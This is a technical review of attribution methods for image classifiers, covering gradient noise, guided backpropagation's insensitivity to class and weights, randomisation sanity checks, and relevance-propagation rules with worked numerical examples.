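| Change | Effect on the ratio |
|---|---|
| More filters per layer | Rises, roughly with the square root of their number |
| More layers | Falls |
| Adding ReLUs or max-pooling | Falls sharply |

In a separate test with ResNet18, giving every network the same initial weights raised the average ratio from 0.69 to 0.83. The maps still highlighted different features, so the order of the training images must also matter.

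Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) separated these sources of randomness in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*. They trained pools of 100 networks, and in each pool they varied only the initial weights, the order of the training data, or dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. They compared the highest-scoring inputs of networks that had similar accuracy and predicted the same class. Varying the initial weights generally gave the least agreement for tabular data, while the three sources differed less for images. The researchers caution that disagreement between attributions is not conclusive evidence that the networks work differently inside.

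Other attribution methods do not remove the disagreement. On CIFAR-10, Woerl and colleagues found a ratio of 0.74 for integrated gradients with ResNet18, and 0.79 when they added SmoothGrad. Only Grad-CAM exceeded 1, reaching 1.59 when they applied it near the top of the network.

Woerl and colleagues reduce the noise by averaging the maps of many separately trained networks. Random differences shrink with the square root of the number of networks, so averaging 30 maps improves the signal-to-noise ratio about 5.5 times and averaging 50 improves it about seven times. Training all those networks takes much more computation, and the averaged map no longer explains any single network. Woerl and colleagues wanted to learn about the world from a trained model, for instance which features of a tissue sample predict how a patient will respond to treatment, and the quirks of a single network are a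 nuisance for that purpose. But a bank that has to explain why its model rejected a loan needs a map that includes the quirks of the model it used.

### Noisy maps and wrong maps

Most of these explanations are compatible. One of the abrupt changes that make derivatives fluctuate occurs when a different pixel becomes the largest in a max-pooling window. A network that lets background features through has more active units in the background, so more units there can switch. Disagreement between training runs seems to be a partly separate problem. Replacing ReLUs with softplus removed about half of the speckle in the networks of Mehrpanah and colleagues. But when Woerl and colleagues made the same replacement in VGG19, another convolutional network, the disagreement stayed much the same.

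Despite these causes of noise, the gradient is still correct for small changes. If a pixel has a lower value than its neighbour in a max-pooling window, changing it slightly has no effect through that window, so zero is the correct derivative. The linear classifier's checkerboard map is correct for changes of any size. A clean map can still be wrong, because a saturated feature gets a score of zero however much it contributed, and a map full of zeros has no speckle.

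Researchers still disagree about whether the fine detail in a gradient map is worth keeping. Muzellec and colleagues call it an artefact and remove it with a filter that keeps only the broader patterns. They choose the filter's cut-off for each network and method by maximising a score based on how the prediction changes as pixels are removed or added in order of attribution. On ImageNet photographs not used to choose the cut-off, filtering raised the ResNet50 score from 0.18 to 0.28 for raw gradients and from 0.23 to 0.37 for SmoothGrad. The best method that needs no gradients scored 0.41 but took over ten minutes for 100 images, while filtered raw gradients took about a second.

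However, filtering hardly changed a different score, which compares attributions with the effect of removing random sets of pixels. Muzellec and colleagues discount that score because it favours fine detail even in random maps. They also found that filtered gradients predicted the effect of small changes almost as well as unfiltered gradients did, and concluded that the fine detail carries no information.

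Mehrpanah and colleagues argue the opposite, that speckle reflects the network's real reliance on fine detail, so smoothing it away makes an explanation less faithful. They measure this loss of faithfulness by how much a method changes the raw gradient's average spatial frequency. The raw gradient is perfectly faithful by definition under this measure, so the measure cannot be used to judge whether the raw gradient is a good explanation.

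Whether filtering a gradient map loses information seems to depend on how the image changes. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have gradients of 3 and −1, which a filter smooths to 1 and 1. If both pixels brighten by 0.1, both maps predict that the score rises by 0.2. If only the left pixel brightens by 0.1, the raw gradient predicts a rise of 0.3 and the filtered one predicts 0.1. For a small enough change, the raw gradient is right. The finding that filtering loses almost nothing may therefore hold for changes that affect neighbouring pixels alike, but not for finer ones.

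Networks can be very sensitive to small changes in an image. Smilkov and colleagues note that a few pixels usually have much larger gradients than the rest, and that other researchers had exploited this to make adversarial examples, images altered in ways that people cannot see but that mislead the network. Someone checking for that weakness needs the unfiltered map. A filtered map is probably more useful for finding out whether the network relied on the gazelle or the grass, provided that a test of larger changes, such as covering the animal, confirms what the map shows.

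## 2016–2023: Guided backpropagation is found to ignore the class and the weights

Zeiler and Fergus built DeconvNet, and Springenberg and colleagues built guided backpropagation, to show what activates a chosen unit in a network, so the pictures should change when the unit changes. Mahendran and Vedaldi tested this in 2016. They ran a photograph of a house through the image classifier AlexNet and recorded which ReLUs were on and which position held the maximum in each pooling window. Keeping that record fixed, they started the backward pass from the most active unit in a layer, then from a random unit, and then from a random positive mixture of all the units. The pictures barely differed, particularly for deep layers such as the last one, where each unit is the logit of one class.

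The forward pass determines most of the picture through the ReLU masks and pooling switches, which record where units fired but not how strongly. Mahendran and Vedaldi compare them to the phases in a Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. Scrambling the strengths of the waves but keeping their positions leaves the edges of the image recognisable.

This casts some doubt on the early pictures of hidden units. Zeiler and Fergus had picked images that strongly activated a unit, so each image was already a good example of what the unit responds to before they applied DeconvNet. Any method that outlined the main object would have seemed to reveal what activated the unit.

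The maps were still useful for finding objects. Mahendran and Vedaldi fed them to a segmentation program on 4,276 ImageNet images and measured how well the predicted object overlapped the true one. With AlexNet, raw gradients scored 57%, the version with both masks 56% and DeconvNet 48%, while using the same blob for every image scored 46%. Just over half of the object classes were missing from the network's training data, which suggests that the maps were finding foreground objects in general.

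### Recovering an image from random weights

In 2018, Nie and colleagues offered an explanation of why the masked maps ignore the class. They analysed a network whose weights are all random, so it has learned nothing about any class. It has one convolutional layer with N filters, a ReLU, and a final layer that computes the logits. They call this a three-layer network because they count the input. Each weight is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation c.

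Take one patch of the image, the same size as the filters, and write it as a list of numbers y. Filter wᵢ fires on the patch if wᵢ·y is positive. Let vᵢ be the weight from that unit to the chosen logit. The three methods send the following sums back to the patch:

Raw gradient: Σ vᵢ · 1[wᵢ·y > 0] · wᵢ

DeconvNet: Σ ReLU(vᵢ) · wᵢ

Guided backpropagation: Σ ReLU(vᵢ) · 1[wᵢ·y > 0] · wᵢ

Now split each filter into a part that points along the patch and a part at right angles to it. A filter fires only if the part along the patch is positive, but the part at right angles can point anywhere. Over many filters, the parts at right angles average to zero, and what remains points along the patch:

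average of 1[wᵢ·y > 0] · wᵢ = (c/√(2π)) · y/‖y‖

where ‖y‖ is the length of y. In other words, the filters that fire on a patch add up to a picture of the patch, even though each of them is random.

In the raw gradient, this picture cancels out. The weights vᵢ are as often negative as positive, so half of the filters add the patch and the other half subtract it. The backward mask removes the negative weights, and the average of ReLU(vᵢ) is c/√(2π). Because the vᵢ and the wᵢ are independent, the two averages multiply, and guided backpropagation returns approximately

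N · (c²/2π) · y/‖y‖

The random variation around this value grows only with √N, so with enough filters the patch dominates. The choice of class changes the individual vᵢ but not their average, so every class gets nearly the same picture. DeconvNet keeps the positive weights but omits the forward mask, so it adds up all the filters, including those that didn't fire, which average to zero.

The cancellation is exact in a small example with the patch (1, 0) and four filters, (1, 2), (1, −2), (−1, 2) and (−1, −2). Two units use each filter, one with a weight of 1 to the logit and one with a weight of −1. Only the first two filters fire.

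| Method | Average weight | Average filter | Sum sent back in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | Zero | Along the patch | (0, 0) |
| DeconvNet | Positive | Zero | (0, 0) |
| Guided backpropagation | Positive | Along the patch | (2, 0) |

The two units for each filter always cancel in this network, so the logit is zero for every patch and the zero gradient is correct. Guided backpropagation still draws the patch, and it would draw the same one for a second class with all the weights reversed. With truly random weights the cancellation is imperfect, so raw gradients and DeconvNet return noise instead of zeros.

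The backward pass forms the full map by adding the patches where they overlap. The sum is proportional to the original image if all the patches have the same length ‖y‖, which Nie and colleagues assume. In a real photograph, dividing by ‖y‖ would make faint patches too bright relative to the rest, but the picture would still be recognisable.

### Small filters and max-pooling

The number of filters needed for a good picture grows with the size of the filters. A 3 × 3 filter on a colour image has only 27 weights, and Nie and colleagues estimate that at most a few thousand such filters would bring the error in the average below 0.1. In a fully connected network, each unit is in effect a filter that covers the whole image. Guided backpropagation returned noise on such a network with 150,528 input values and 4,096 hidden units. Even when Nie and colleagues shrank the image to 64 × 64 pixels and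 used 70,000 hidden units, the picture was worse than one from a convolutional network with 64 filters.

DeconvNet needs max-pooling because the pooling switches replace the forward mask that DeconvNet lacks. Adding a pooling layer to the random convolutional network turned DeconvNet's output from noise into a recognisable cat, while the raw gradient remained noise. Nie and colleagues also argue that depth makes little difference, because in a deep random network the signal reaching the first layer still behaves like a set of independent random weights. When they tested this on VGG-16, a standard 16-layer network, with random weights, guided backpropagation and DeconvNet both reproduced the cat in fine detail.

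### Trained weights

The theorem does not cover trained networks, because their weights are not independent. First-layer filters, for instance, learn to detect edges, so patches without edges tend to drop out of the map. Nie and colleagues argue that the resulting map is a partial copy of the image, and that the class does not affect which parts remain.

Their argument for trained networks has a weak step. They plotted the weights of two units in VGG-16's first fully connected layer and found that the histograms were nearly identical. From this they inferred that the masked signals of any two units in the layer are also nearly identical, so every class combines the same pictures. But two units can have the same histogram with their weights in a completely different order. Sixt and colleagues later gave a better explanation, based on what happens when a backward pass multiplies many non-negative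 matrices.

The experiments are more convincing. For a photograph of a tabby cat, Nie and colleagues computed maps for the top class and several random ones. The raw gradient map changed greatly with the class, while the maps from guided backpropagation and DeconvNet stayed almost the same. They then chose two random classes for each of 10,000 ImageNet images and measured the distance between each method's maps for those classes. The average distance was much larger for raw gradients than for either masked method. The masked methods are therefore class-insensitive, meaning that they produce nearly the same map for every class.

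In another test, Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The masked maps hardly changed, but the raw gradient map changed a great deal. Smilkov and colleagues had already found that raw gradients can change sharply under a tiny disturbance that leaves the prediction unchanged. The change in the raw gradient map therefore doesn't show that the map highlights the pixels that matter for the decision, although Nie and colleagues take it as evidence that the map does.

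The distance between maps for different classes has a similar problem. Two unrelated noise patterns are also far apart, so a large distance does not show that a map contains evidence about its class. This may explain why Nie and colleagues cite Mahendran and Vedaldi to support the claim that raw gradients are class-sensitive, even though Mahendran and Vedaldi reported that raw gradient maps also barely changed with the unit. Mahendran and Vedaldi judged the maps by eye, and a viewer mostly notices where a map is bright. Both observations can be right if a raw gradient map stays bright on the same object while its individual pixels change.

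The masked maps do depend on some of the weights. Nie and colleagues loaded trained weights into the lower layers of VGG-16 and left the rest random. As they added trained convolutional layers, guided backpropagation removed more of the background. Adding the trained fully connected layers at the top made almost no difference. Randomising a single layer of a trained network had the largest effect at the bottom. A random first layer blurred the map, while a random layer near the top of the convolutional stack left it clean. Guided backpropagation can show something about what the early layers let through, but very little about how the network chooses a class.

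### Randomising the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turned this kind of observation into a general test, called the parameter randomisation test. It compares a method's map for a trained network with its map for the same network after some or all of the learned weights are replaced with random ones. If the maps are nearly the same, the method can't help anyone find faults in what the network learned.

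Adebayo and colleagues randomised weights in two ways. In cascading randomisation, they started at the logits and worked down to the first layer, computing a new map at each stage. In independent randomisation, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in the others. They randomised Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, in 17 stages. They also tested a small convolutional network and a fully connected network on handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST.

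They compared maps with four measures. Two were Spearman correlations, one computed on the signed scores and the other on their absolute values. Spearman correlation compares how two maps rank the pixels, and is 1 when the rankings are the same and about 0 when they are unrelated. The third measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows, and the fourth compares the directions of edges in the two maps.

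Besides the older methods, they tested Grad-CAM, which works at the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. This layer has a stack of feature maps A₁, A₂ and so on. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the logit over all the positions in each feature map to get one weight αₖ per map, then computes

ReLU(Σ αₖAₖ)

Suppose two feature maps have values (3, 0) and (0, 2) at two positions, and weights of 1 and −1. Their weighted sum is (3, −2). The ReLU turns this into (3, 0), which keeps the evidence for the class at the first position and removes the evidence against it at the second. The resulting map is coarse because the last convolutional layer has far fewer positions than the image has pixels. Guided Grad-CAM adds detail by enlarging this map and multiplying it by the guided backpropagation map.

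Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps hardly changed in any of the networks, whichever layers were given random weights. Adebayo and colleagues took a network trained to estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the hand and replaced all its weights with random values. The new guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the original.

Raw gradients and Grad-CAM did change. Raw gradients were almost bound to, since the gradient of a linear model is its weights. Grad-CAM's result is less clear-cut than often reported. By SSIM on Inception v3, its maps stayed about as similar to the originals as those of guided backpropagation, possibly because smooth, coarse maps tend to resemble one another.

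Integrated gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. Their maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomized, because both methods multiply the image into the map. The maps' absolute values also stayed highly correlated with those of the original maps, but the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Someone who only looked at the pictures could easily have missed that the signs had changed.

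### Random labels and edge detectors

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them until its training accuracy exceeded 95%. The network could only memorise its training set, so it did no better than guessing on new images. If an explanation is the same for this network as for one trained on the true labels, it cannot reflect the real relationship between images and labels.

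The maps from raw gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM changed substantially. Guided backpropagation's maps changed too, but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. Integrated gradients and gradient × input still showed the digit, though with different signs. A person could have mistaken the maps from these last three methods for explanations of a network that had learned to recognize digits.

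Adebayo and colleagues then compared the attribution maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks abrupt changes in brightness and has no access to any network. The edge detector's output looked strikingly like the guided backpropagation maps. Nie and colleagues made a similar comparison, detecting edges by subtracting from each pixel the one to its left. They also found a strong resemblance, but guided backpropagation on a trained network removed some background that the edge detector kept.

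A small network shows where the edges can come from. It slides one 3 × 3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position, and adds up the results. A pixel away from the border belongs to nine filter positions, so its gradient is the sum of the filter weights from the positions whose ReLUs are on. In a uniform area, all nine positions receive the same input, so their ReLUs are all on or all off, and neighbouring pixels have the same gradient. Near an edge, some are on and others are off, so the gradient changes. The raw gradient in this network therefore also shows edges. They don't cancel out because every filter position has the same positive weight in the output, and the backward mask creates a similar situation in larger networks.

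A map that looks like the output of an edge detector may still be accurate, since the network may rely on edges. The more serious problem is that a viewer who expects the network to use the bird's outline will accept a picture of the outline as confirmation.

### Signs and black pixels

Adebayo and colleagues had first made a much broader claim in a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). They reported that explanations in general looked similar for trained and random networks, but they measured similarity only by the rank correlation of absolute values. In a note on that paper, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) showed that this measure had produced much of the similarity for integrated gradients.

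Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical image of a handwritten digit are black. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives each of them a score of exactly zero, whatever the network's weights. Two maps that share hundreds of zeros have a high rank correlation even if their other values are unrelated. Sundararajan and Taly generated pairs of lists of random positive numbers, each as long as a digit image, and set the same half of the entries to zero in both lists. The rank correlation between the two lists was above 0.8.

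They repeated the weight test with 50 digit images. When they left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped to about 0.4 as soon as the output layer was randomized. Multiplying the same image by two unrelated random vectors gave about the same correlation, so the remaining 0.4 reflects the brightness of the pixels. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero even with the black pixels included.

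Their pictures also changed once they displayed positive and negative scores separately, with parts of an 8 switching from positive to negative as more layers became random. Ordinary pictures also hide the size of the scores, because software stretches each map to the full range of brightness. The total of the scores fell toward zero as the weights became random, which completeness requires when the network no longer gives the digit a high score.

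This is a good defence of integrated gradients against this particular charge, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* responded by also reporting signed correlations. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, confirmed that without the multiplication, the SSIM between maps from trained and randomised Inception models was roughly half as high. For a text classifier, the scores changed readily when the model was randomised, with or without the multiplication. They suggest this is because a word's score sums the scores of many input values, and the positive and negative ones largely cancel.

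None of this changes the result for guided backpropagation. Its maps stayed similar on ImageNet by SSIM, which Adebayo and colleagues computed with the signs intact. The method also doesn't multiply by the image.

### The choice of task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, defend guided backpropagation. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a trained network should respond to it and a random network might too. A correct method could then give similar maps for both networks because of the task, not because it ignores the weights. ImageNet photographs, which often have one large object in the centre, could have the same effect.

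They therefore designed tasks for which a trained network's map should differ from a random network's. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit. For photographs, they placed two small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, side by side. The label always came from the same group of five classes, which included espresso, so the network could learn to ignore the other picture.

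Guided backpropagation passed in every case. In the espresso and baboon example, its map covered only the espresso when the network was trained, but covered both pictures when the network's weights were random. Raw gradients passed too. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer one method over the other, and that it may be too weak to distinguish between methods at all.

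The experiments refute the strong claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the weights. The partly trained VGG-16 would also lead us to expect these results, since trained convolutional layers can remove parts of an image that the network does not use. But Yona and Greenfeld mainly show example maps, and they did not test whether guided backpropagation distinguishes between classes within one network. A network trained to ignore baboons could produce maps that omit the baboon for every class. The original result still holds for ordinary photographs, where users are more likely to apply the method.

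### What random top layers leave in place

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) began *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* with two tests that ranked attribution methods differently. In the first, they replaced the 30 image regions that each method scored highest with blurred copies, one after another, and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better on this test than raw gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients, but guided backpropagation did worse than those three on the randomisation test.

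Part of their explanation is that the randomisation test rewards noise. SSIM includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) ÷ (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a window, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1, a covariance of 0.5 makes the factor about 0.5, and a covariance of 0 makes it almost 0. A method that returned fresh random noise each time would therefore get a nearly perfect result. The original paper's own calibration illustrates the point. When Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps with random noise, all four measures were close to zero.

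Raw gradients are noisy, so some of their advantage on this test may come from the noise. A low similarity score could mean that a method depends on the weights, or only that it tends to produce different noise each time.

The rest of the explanation is that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network unchanged. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of lake, the upper layers cannot respond to it either, whether they are trained or random, so a faithful map should leave out the lake in both cases. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose a layer has two equally large groups of units, one ten times as active as the other. If the next layer's weights are random and the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's contribution will exceed it only about 3% of the time.

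Skip connections preserve even more of the signal. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the logits remained strongly correlated with the originals because most of the signal bypassed that layer. A faithful explanation should then also change little. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) argues more generally that if a partly random network still makes meaningful predictions, an unchanged explanation may not indicate a flaw in the method.

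These are strong reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change, and Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to establish whether random weights have any effect. They do less to excuse guided backpropagation, because they explain why some similarity should survive when the lower layers are still trained, but not why the map of the hand X-ray survived when every layer was random. The blurring test doesn't settle the matter in guided backpropagation's favour either. Blurring does the most damage at sharp edges, where guided backpropagation is brightest, so it would be useful to know how well a plain edge detector does on the same test. Binder and colleagues also say that this kind of test is imperfect, partly because different alterations give different results.

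### Revised tests

Hedström et al. (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, proposed two fixes for the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). Smooth MPRT uses repeated sampling to reduce the effect of noise. Efficient MPRT randomises the whole network once and measures how much more complex the map becomes, instead of comparing pairs of maps. This removes the dependence on the order of the layers and on measures such as SSIM. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) develops both versions further.

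Efficient MPRT is also limited by its assumption that a random network's map should be more complex than a trained network's. A method whose map changed completely but stayed equally complex would get no credit, and a raw gradient map that is already noisy may have little room to become more complex.

Class-insensitivity needs a separate test because a method could depend on the weights and still give the same map for every class. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of classifiers for satellite and aerial images, uses Efficient MPRT alongside a test called Random Logit, which computes the SSIM between the map for the correct class and the map for another class. Nie and colleagues made a similar comparison using distances. Random Logit also has the weakness of SSIM, so a method can score well by returning unrelated noise for each class.

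Researchers still use the original test, but more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats it as a complementary diagnostic because of Binder and colleagues' objections. After the last three layers of a VGG-16 network were randomised, the maps from one method, SplitLRP, still had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals. *Playing the network backward* (2026) randomises all the layers in turn but leaves out SSIM, citing the same objections.

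Whether a method needs to pass these tests depends on its use. Mahendran and Vedaldi could outline objects with maps that barely depended on the class, because outlining an object does not require knowing why the network chose a label. A method does need to pass if it is used to find out why a network confused a panda with a hat, or whether the network learned anything from its training labels.

But passing these tests doesn't prove that a method is faithful. Sarpong and Commey point out that a method can pass both the weight and the label test and still be uninformative. For example, a program could use the network's weights and the chosen class to seed a random-number generator, then print the numbers as a map. The map would change completely with new weights, new training labels or a different class, so the program would pass all three tests even though the map explains nothing.

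## 2015–2025: Backward rules that pass only positive relevance

Guided backpropagation assigns each pixel a number with no defined meaning. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a logit among the units of each layer in turn, is designed to make each pixel's score its share of the classifier's output, positive if the pixel is evidence for the class and negative if it is evidence against. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) therefore requires the total relevance to stay the same in every layer.

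Like completeness, this conservation requirement constrains only the total relevance. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) point out that a method could satisfy it by spreading the output evenly over all the pixels or by assigning all of it to the first pixel.

### The z-rule and the z⁺-rule

The basic rule for dividing relevance, called the z-rule, is the proportional one described earlier. If xᵢ is the activation of lower unit i, wᵢⱼ its weight to upper unit j, and Rⱼ the relevance of unit j, then

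Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ ÷ Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

Relevance passes through a ReLU unchanged. This is the rule that matches gradient × input in a ReLU network without biases.

The division becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Suppose a unit with a relevance of 1 receives contributions of 100 and −99.9. Their sum is 0.1, so the z-rule sends 1,000 to one input and −999 to the other. The ε-rule, which ε-LRP uses, adds a constant to the denominator. A constant of 0.1 reduces the scores to 500 and −499.5, but half of the relevance is lost.

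Bach and colleagues also proposed dividing positive and negative contributions separately. In the notation of later papers, this αβ-rule distributes α times the unit's relevance among the positive contributions and −β times its relevance among the negative ones, with α − β = 1 so that the total stays the same. With α = 2 and β = 1, the two inputs in the example get 2 and −1. With α = 1 and β = 0, they get 1 and 0. That last setting, LRP-α1β0, ignores negative contributions altogether. For inputs that are never negative, it is the z⁺-rule:

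Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ ÷ Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ

where wᵢⱼ⁺ is the weight if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

The small network from earlier shows what the z⁺-rule loses. Let p = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and q = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). At the input (2, 1), p = 3 and q = 1.

| Logit | Value | z-rule | z⁺-rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2p + 5q | 11 | (14, −3) | (9, 2) |
| p − q | 2 | (0, 2) | (1.33, 0.67) |

Under both rules, the input relevances sum to the logit. But setting x₂ to zero raises the first logit from 11 to 14, so the z-rule's −3 is right and the z⁺-rule's 2 has the wrong sign. In the second logit, the effects of x₁ through p and q cancel as long as x₁ is at least as large as x₂, so the logit equals 2x₂. The z⁺-rule drops q's negative contribution and assigns two-thirds of the relevance to x₁.

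### Two routes to the same rule

Montavon and colleagues considered the choice of LRP's rules mainly heuristic and looked for a principle behind it. Their method, Deep Taylor Decomposition, applies a first-order Taylor expansion to one unit at a time. It picks a root point, a set of input values at which the unit's relevance is zero, and scores each input by multiplying its slope by its difference from its value at the root point.

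For the unit q at (2, 1), lowering x₁, the input with the positive weight, brings the output to zero at (1, 1). Only x₁ has moved, so it gets all of the relevance. For units with non-negative inputs, Montavon and colleagues always choose the root this way, shrinking the inputs with positive weights and leaving the others unchanged, which gives the z⁺-rule. But raising x₂ to 2 also brings the output to zero, and with that root x₂ would get all of the relevance. The nearest root, (1.5, 1.5), splits the relevance equally. The root point is a kind of baseline, and the z⁺-rule favors positive weights because of how that point is chosen.

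*A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) adds the condition that the root point must lie in the same linear region as the input. The slope in another region can be quite different, and the approximation error then has no limit.

Montavon and colleagues wanted positive scores, which they acknowledge amounts to assuming that no pixel counts against the class. Because pixel values may be negative after preprocessing, they derived a separate rule for them, the zᴮ-rule, from the lowest and highest values a pixel can take. They tested it on a network trained to detect a digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit from 4 to 9. Most of the relevance fell on the target digit, while squared gradients put a considerable amount on the empty border. This is a fairly good result, but the network had only one hidden layer.

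Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, reached the same formula from a model of human visual attention. Their random walk starts at the class's output unit and steps down through the network. It moves from unit j to lower unit i with a probability proportional to xᵢwᵢⱼ⁺, and a unit's score is the probability that the walk visits it. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* notes that using LRP-α1β0 in every layer is equivalent to Excitation Backprop.

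Zhang and colleagues noticed that in a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, the map for "elephant" also highlighted the zebra. To correct this, they created a "non-elephant" unit by reversing the signs of all the elephant unit's weights, then subtracted its map from the elephant map.

They measured the effect with a pointing game, in which a method scores a hit if its brightest point lies on an object of the requested class. These are results for GoogleNet on the harder images of a standard set, PASCAL VOC, where the object is small and another class is present:

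| Method | Hits |
|---|---|
| Always pointing at the centre | 42.6% |
| DeconvNet | 49.4% |
| LRP | 50.2% |
| Excitation Backprop | 60.4% |
| Raw gradient | 61.4% |
| Contrastive Excitation Backprop | 72.3% |

Without the subtraction, Excitation Backprop did no better than the raw gradient. But the plain version did better than the contrastive one at drawing a box around the main object of an ImageNet photograph, with an error of 38.7% against 57.0%, because the contrastive map usually covered only the most distinctive part of the object. This suggests that poor separation of classes can help a map outline whole objects.

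### Signal and distractor

In *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017), Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues argued that DeconvNet, guided backpropagation and LRP give the wrong explanation even for a linear model, the simplest neural network.

Suppose each input is the sum of a signal s, which the model should report, and a distractor d, which it should ignore. The signal lies along the direction (1, 0) and the distractor along (1, 1):

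x = s·(1, 0) + d·(1, 1) = (s + d, d)

To recover s, the model has to subtract the second input from the first, so its weights, which are also its gradient, are (1, −1). The second input contains no signal, but its weight has the same magnitude as the first one's because it cancels the distractor. If the distractor lay along (1, 2) instead, the weights would be (1, −0.5), although the signal had not changed. In this sense the gradient reflects the distractor more than the signal.

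Multiplying by the input does not help. With s = 3 and d = 2, the input is (5, 2) and the output is 3. Gradient × input and the z-rule both give (5, −2), so the distractor's value of 2 appears in both scores. The z⁺-rule gives (3, 0), which happens to be right. But if the distractor lies along (1, −1), the weights become (1, 1). A signal of 3 and a distractor of −2 then produce the input (1, 2), and the z⁺-rule also gives (1, 2), assigning most of the credit to the second input, which contains no signal.

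The remedy is to estimate the signal direction from data. An input that carries signal should vary together with the model's output, while a pure distractor should not. For a unit with weights w and inputs with covariance matrix C, the estimated direction, or pattern, is

a = Cw ÷ (wᵀCw)

If s and d are independent and each has variance 1, C has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Then Cw is (1, 0) and wᵀCw is 1, so the pattern is (1, 0), which is the signal direction. PatternNet replaces the weights with these patterns in the backward pass. PatternAttribution instead uses each weight multiplied by the matching pattern entry.

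This is a convincing argument against treating a large gradient as a sign of where the evidence lies. It is less clear that it makes the gradient wrong. The linear model does use its second input, and setting that input to zero would raise the output from 3 to 5, which an attribution of zero would not reveal. PatternNet describes where the signal is in the data, so the same weights get a different explanation if the data change. A biologist looking for the region of a scan that carries information about a disease would want the pattern, while an engineer worried about what could disrupt the model would want the weights.

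### Products of non-negative matrices

Sixt and colleagues found that most of these rules share a fault that appears only in deep networks. Under the z⁺-rule, each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Each column of the matrix gives the shares of one upper unit's relevance that go to the lower units. The backward pass applies the product of these matrices to a vector that selects the class.

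A product of non-negative matrices tends toward rank 1, which means that all its columns point in the same direction. A matrix with the columns (2, 1) and (1, 2) shows how quickly this can happen when we multiply it by itself:

| Layers | Columns of the product | Cosine between columns | Shares if all relevance starts at the first unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) and (1, 2) | 0.80 | 67% and 33% |
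| 2 | (5, 4) and (4, 5) | 0.976 | 56% and 44% |
| 3 | (14, 13) and (13, 14) | 0.997 | 52% and 48% |

If the cosine were 1, the columns would be exactly parallel, and the later layers could change the length of the resulting vector but not its direction. Software rescales a map before displaying it, so the pictures for two classes would be identical.

The proof by Sixt and colleagues rests on a geometric argument. The columns of the first matrix mark the edges of a cone. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix produces positive mixtures of those columns, which stay inside the cone. In the network with p and q, for instance, the z⁺-rule gives x₁ two-thirds of p's relevance and all of q's, so x₁ receives at least two-thirds of the total, whatever positive relevance the upper layers assign to p and q. The cone usually narrows with each further layer.

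Negative entries can prevent this. For example, a matrix with columns (1, 1) and (−1, 1) has columns at right angles, and they stay at right angles however often we multiply the matrix by itself.

The theorem concerns an infinite product. It also excludes some cases, such as matrices that approach a form with two columns at right angles. Non-negative columns are at right angles only when they have no inputs in common. Real networks have finitely many layers, so Sixt and colleagues simulated a chain of random non-negative matrices with the layer sizes of VGG-16. After seven multiplications, the columns were parallel to within rounding error. Convolutions slow this convergence because units at distant positions share no inputs. With 1 × 1 filters, the columns converge only within each position of the image. Overlapping filters gradually spread the convergence across positions.

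### The experiments on VGG-16 and ResNet-50

Sixt and colleagues tested the methods on 200 validation images, using VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network. To measure convergence, they replaced the relevance at an upper layer with two random vectors, sent both back through the network, and computed the cosine between them at each layer. They used five random vectors per image. A cosine near 1 means the backward pass has erased the difference between the two vectors.

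The cosine reached at least 0.99 for every modified backward rule except the z-rule and DeepLIFT. LRP-α1β0 and PatternNet were among the fastest to converge. The median cosine for LRP-α1β0 was within a millionth of 1 even on the six-layer network.

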